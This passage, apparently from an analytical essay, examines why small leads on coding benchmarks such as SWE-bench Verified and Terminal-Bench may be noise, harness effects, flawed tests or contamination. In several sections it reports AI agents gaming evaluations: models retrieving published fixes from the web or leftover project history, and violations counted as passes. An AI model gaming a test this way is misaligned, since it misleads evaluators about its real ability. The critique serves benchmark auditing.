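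For memory, Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the kill limit separately, so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the guaranteed amount met this condition. In a small experiment, however, almost any two levels will produce scores within noise of each other. To support claims about gains of under one point, the calibration would need an equivalence test with a margin well below one point.

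When testers cannot match conditions, they can at least publish them. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that leaderboards require each result to list the model, the harness and dataset versions, and an identifier for the environment. SWE-bench's maintainers already use version numbers to mark changes to their leaderboard's standard harness, and they say they do not tune it for higher scores.

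Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to reset the benchmark's time, processor and memory limits, running the tasks with a large surplus of resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. The new version also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8.

Version numbers now show which old results remain valid. If the first number changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, the tasks or resources have changed and testers must run the systems again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the old attempts, and if the third changes, the old results remain valid. This prevents mistaken comparisons of scores across different limits.

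Even under the new limits, Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The developers had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs, which they say might have helped.

A tester can also check whether a lead holds under different conditions by repeating the comparison with, for example, twice as much time or a second harness. If Opus 5 led by three tasks in one harness and trailed by three in another, more runs in the first harness would not show which model was better.

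### When the harness is part of the product

Claude Code subscribers pay for Anthropic's harness, prompts and default settings as well as the model, so one can reasonably object that removing harness effects removes part of the product. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, argue for comparing pairs of harness and model. They tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Scores for the same model differed by at most 8 points across harnesses, mostly within the noise, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. Buyers would want to know about that difference in token use, which a comparison in a single harness cannot show.

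The objection is right for people choosing between finished products, because a better harness or a faster service is a real advantage to them. But the tester's memory limits, crashed containers and missing tasks are not part of any product, so they are still errors in this comparison. Products also change often, so a score applies only to the version tested.

A company that builds its own harness around a model cannot conclude from a product's higher score that the product's model is better, because the harness may have made the difference. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models and leading products to measure the best performance available. It also warns that customizing the harness for each model risks tuning the harness to the benchmark.

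The gap between two models can depend on the harness. Opus 4.8 leads GPT 5.5 by 6.0 points when both run in mini-SWE-agent, and by 9.4 points when each runs in its developer's own product. Changing the harnesses and whatever default settings came with them moved the gap by 3.4 points, more than five times Opus 5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro.

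## When the remaining failures are faults in the benchmark or its answers have leaked

A lead that persists across every rerun on matched machines can still come from something other than better coding. The leading system may happen to meet a faulty test's unstated requirements, or it may already have been exposed to the fix. Either could produce a three-task lead like Claude Opus 5's over DeepSeek V4 Pro.

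### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the tasks. It ran o3, one of its older reasoning models, on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

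The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) flawed. In 49 of them, the tests require implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. In another 26, the tests check for features that weren't requested in the issue. The other 7 have miscellaneous faults.

The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too strict. The issue is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to take type hints into account. The programmer who fixed the issue wrote a helper function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by name. A fix that handles type hints correctly but has no function with that name fails with an import error.

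The original pull request for sympy-18199 fixed three separate bugs in nthroot_mod, a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, and its tests cover all three. The task describes only one of the bugs, a missing root at zero. OpenAI's models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

### How a system can score 97%

If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Seventeen entries in the Vals AI table are above that. Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones, and DeepSeek V4 Pro must have passed at least 64.

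The models may remember the original fixes, or they may guess the unstated requirements by luck or from the conventions of the surrounding code. The reviewers may also have mistaken hard tasks for impossible ones. This last explanation is at least partly right, since OpenAI itself describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible" and accepts that some models might think of adding get_annotation.

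Other estimates of the share of flawed tasks differ widely. In June 2025, Brand and Denain put it at 5% to 10% of the benchmark. They read 40 of the 85 tasks that all of the top five submissions had failed, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark. Also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved gives 10%.

Part of the difference from OpenAI's figure comes from the choice of tasks. At Brand and Denain's rate of 35%, OpenAI's larger group of 138 would contain 48 flawed tasks, just under 10% of the benchmark. The rest comes from OpenAI's reviewers finding faults in a larger share of the tasks they read. Brand and Denain's sample of 40 probably didn't produce this gap by chance, because the 95% interval for their 14 flawed tasks is 22% to 50%, entirely below OpenAI's rate. A lenient standard doesn't explain it either, because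 they deliberately counted even minor mismatches between issue and tests. OpenAI had more people looking at each task, which may have helped them notice more faults. Its 16.4% is also a minimum, since it did not audit the other 362 tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models each read the issue and tests for all 500 tasks and judge whether a competent developer's correct fix could fail. Both models flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. On tasks that people had already classified, the pair caught 89% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, although most of the classified tasks were clear cases.

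| Estimate | Tasks examined | Flawed share of the benchmark | Flawed tasks that Opus 5 must have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 | 5% to 10% | at least 10 to 35 |
| OpenAI | 138 | at least 16.4% | at least 67 |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 500 | 23% | at least 102 |

Even on the lowest estimate, Opus 5 passed at least ten flawed tasks. A model can therefore score above 84%, but any such score must include some tasks where fixing the bug as described might not have been enough.

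To check their flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests of flagged tasks. They then regraded 2,186 failed patches (proposed code changes) from the top 30 submissions, and 61% passed the loosened tests. Some of the patches that passed may still be wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. If all the new passes on flagged tasks counted, each submission would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

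Some evidence also suggests that wrongly rejected patches are rare. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers to review 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one task. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and a patch can be wrong even when the test that rejects it is flawed.

### Fixes that models remember

Contamination means that a model saw the tasks or their solutions before the test, usually in its training data. OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django might have added an edit_only parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, which looks much more like memory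 than a guess.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, for up to 15 turns. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 wrote out the original fix to one of Django's login functions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled a fix from the task's identifier alone. All three had clearly been trained on some of the answers. But OpenAI published examples rather than counts, so we can't tell from them how much contamination raised any score.

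In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure leakage by showing models small pieces of each issue, without any code, and having human experts judge what the models recalled. Every model recalled details of the actual patch or tests for more than 18% of the tasks. Two of the models still solved fewer than half of the 500 tasks, so remembering part of a fix does not guarantee a pass.

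The researchers then disguised the projects without changing what the code did. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug. Django's QuerySet class might become LedgerSuite. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, mostly because of the new names. The largest fall was on 300 tasks selected for strong signs of leakage.

Strange names could make any code harder to follow, so the team also tested GPT-5.4 mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It scored 17.27% both with and without the disguise, whereas on SWE-bench Verified the disguise had lowered its score by 11.2 points, or about a quarter. This supports the memory explanation only weakly, because a quarter of 17.27% is about 4 points, close to one standard error on 110 tasks.

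For small gains, differences in how much each model has memorized matter most. The disguise lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 5.2 points more than DeepSeek-v4-Flash's. If just an eighth of that difference comes from one model having memorized more than the other, that share alone is as large as Opus 5's lead.

Some researchers also count a fix suggested in the issue itself as a leak. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues found solutions in the issue text or comments for 32.67% of successful patches. Brand and Denain don't count these as leaks, because real bug reports often suggest a fix. Such hints make a task easier, but every system gets them, so they are unlikely to explain a small lead.

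Contamination does not always explain a lead. *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic filtered out tasks that showed signs of memorisation. According to a companion page on SWE-bench, a Claude model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory, and Anthropic dropped a task for every model if any model's patch looked memorised. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead however strict the filter was. A lead of three tasks would depend much more on the threshold Anthropic chose.

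### Fixes that models look up

A system with internet access can look up a fix instead of remembering it, because the original pull request is public. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, written by Jain for the coding-tool company Cursor, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the published fix. It usually found the fix on the web, and sometimes in later project history that the benchmark had left in the container.

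Jain then removed the project history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

Opus 4.8 did not need most of the fixes it retrieved. It retrieved fixes for about 400 of the tasks it solved, but without them it solved only about 100 fewer tasks. Dan and colleagues saw much the same with another frontier model, which copied the original solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those.

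Looking up fixes can change which model has a small lead. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Composer 2.5 led GPT-5.4 by 0.15 points under the usual conditions but trailed it by 3.6 points under strict conditions that restricted internet access. Cursor, which reported this result, promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, but it had no obvious reason to make Composer, its own model, look worse. The restrictions also prevent legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation, so the results may exaggerate the effect of looking up fixes.

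SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their containers. Vals AI ran its tests in isolated cloud sandboxes but does not say whether the systems could reach the internet. If they could, Opus 5's lead might depend on which system searched more often.

### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

Passing the tests does not guarantee a good fix. METR asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches from three of the benchmark's projects. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the AI systems' approval rates by 68%.

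After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Approval rates averaged 24 points lower than test scores. Some patches were badly written, while others broke different code or failed to fix the bug. The systems had no chance to revise their work after feedback, which human programmers normally get.

Two systems 0.6 points apart on the tests could easily be in the opposite order after review, because one may lose more points than the other. In METR's study, GPT-5's patches had substantially more problems with code quality than those of Anthropic's models. The newest system in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these results may not apply to Opus 5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro.

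Stricter tests can also change the ranking. Aggarwal and Hu describe an earlier project, SWE-ABS, that added tests to SWE-bench Verified. About 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions failed the new tests, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

### What happened when developers repaired the tasks

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 flawed tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Engineers separately reviewed the same 286 tasks, with five engineers on each, and judged 249 flawed (34.1%).

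Some of these faults make a task easier to pass. The engineers found that the main problem on 9.4% of the benchmark was tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes, while the automated pipeline put this at 4.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, yet the best models were already scoring 80.3%.

Dan and colleagues repaired the benchmark by fixing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. When a test required something the instructions left out, they usually added it to the instructions and kept the test. An engineer who had not seen the original task then wrote a fix from the new instructions. They accepted the repair only if that fix passed. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 were ones that no system had solved before the repair. Afterwards, all the frontier systems solved 15.

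On the repaired set, Opus 5 fails four of 642 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 fails six. A two-task gap is too small to show whether the systems differ, so Dan and colleagues go slightly too far when they say that such small differences among the top systems "are not capability differences". The problem with repairing a benchmark is that it may leave almost no failures to compare, as it did here.

Fixing a benchmark can also change how systems rank. The release notes for Terminal-Bench 2.1 (2026) list fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine had depended on outside software that later changed, eight had allowed too little time, memory or other resources, and the others had instructions that did not match their tests. For instance, the task query-optimize asked for a query in PostgreSQL but tested for the output of Spark SQL, a different database language.

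Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page compares the scores of 14 model-harness pairs before and after the repairs. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 12.1. In the same harness, GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.3-Codex by 2.7 points before the repairs and trailed it by 1.8 afterwards. This 4.5-point swing could be partly chance, because it is about 1.8 standard errors if each of the four scores has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, as is typical on that page.

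Even a repaired benchmark can count passes that a system did not earn. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports violations on 10 of 78 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol passed, and on 1 of 78 for GPT-5.5. Removing these passes would change the gap between the two models by nine tasks.

### Reading the discordant tasks

Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got different results on at most 33 tasks, so a small team with access to the patches could read all of them. Reviewers should see the issue, both patches and the test output, but not the names of the systems. If the failing patch resolves the issue, the task is probably flawed. If the passing patch uses a name or value that neither the issue nor the surrounding code suggests, the model may have memorized it. Reviewers can check the session log to see whether the system looked up the answer.

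A patch that closely matches the original fix is weak evidence that the model memorised it, because a simple bug may have only one sensible repair. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of larger coding jobs, compared passing solutions with the originals and found too little similarity to suggest word-for-word copying. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes giving a model the same task in several separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised answer will not vary. This test also works poorly on one-line fixes, which may come out the same every time even if the model has not memorised them.

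Reviewers should decide what counts as a flawed task before they see which system won. Otherwise, they can easily find faults in the tasks that their preferred system failed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 training tasks under a suitable rule. Its AI auditors had to demonstrate a fault by running code, for example by writing a valid alternative fix that the tests rejected. They also never saw how often systems had passed the task. Two groups of models debated 374 tasks, mostly ones they disagreed on or were unsure about, and cleared 171, so a first impression of a fault is often wrong.

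Reviewers have to use the same rule for dropping tasks whether Opus 5 won or lost them. Suppose Opus 5 has nine wins and six losses, and the reviewers drop four of the wins and one of the losses. The systems are then tied at five each. If the reviewers instead drop one win and four losses, Opus 5 leads by eight to two. That doubles its lead from three tasks to six, but the exact p-value is 0.11, so the lead could still be noise.

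The next step is to run both systems several times on the remaining tasks, with access to the published fixes blocked. This shows whether the lead depended on lookup or on a lucky run, but not whether a model remembers the fixes. Checking for memorization requires tasks newer than both models' training data, or tasks that were never published.

Fresh tasks should also be harder. If both systems solved about half of them, detecting the same difference in ability would take about 900 tasks with one run each, compared with 6,500 when scores are near the ceiling. New tasks need an audit too, as SWE-Bench Pro showed. Private tasks are harder to leak, but outsiders can't inspect them for faults.

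### What pruning costs

Dropping OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks would leave 418. If the two systems still disagreed on the same share of tasks, the standard error of the gap would rise by 9%, and the minimum detectable gain would rise from 2.2 to 2.4 points. The comparison would probably lose more power than this, because the strongest systems solve nearly all the sound tasks and may disagree mainly on flawed ones. If pruning cut the number of discordant tasks from 15 to 7, one system would have to solve all seven for a p-value below 0.05.

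Removing flawed tasks can also create a lead where none existed. Suppose systems A and B each fail 15 of 500 tasks, six of them shared. A reviewer inspects only A's failures and drops five tasks as flawed, including three that only A failed and two that both failed. A now solves 485 of the remaining 495 tasks and B solves 482. A leads by 0.6 points, although they started level and all five dropped tasks may have been flawed.

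To avoid this bias, reviewers can inspect both systems' failures, or preferably all the tasks. Reading only failures also misses tests weak enough to accept wrong solutions. OpenAI chose its 138 tasks based on the failures of its own model, o3. If its newer models tend to fail the same tasks, dropping the 82 flawed ones would raise their scores more than their rivals' scores.
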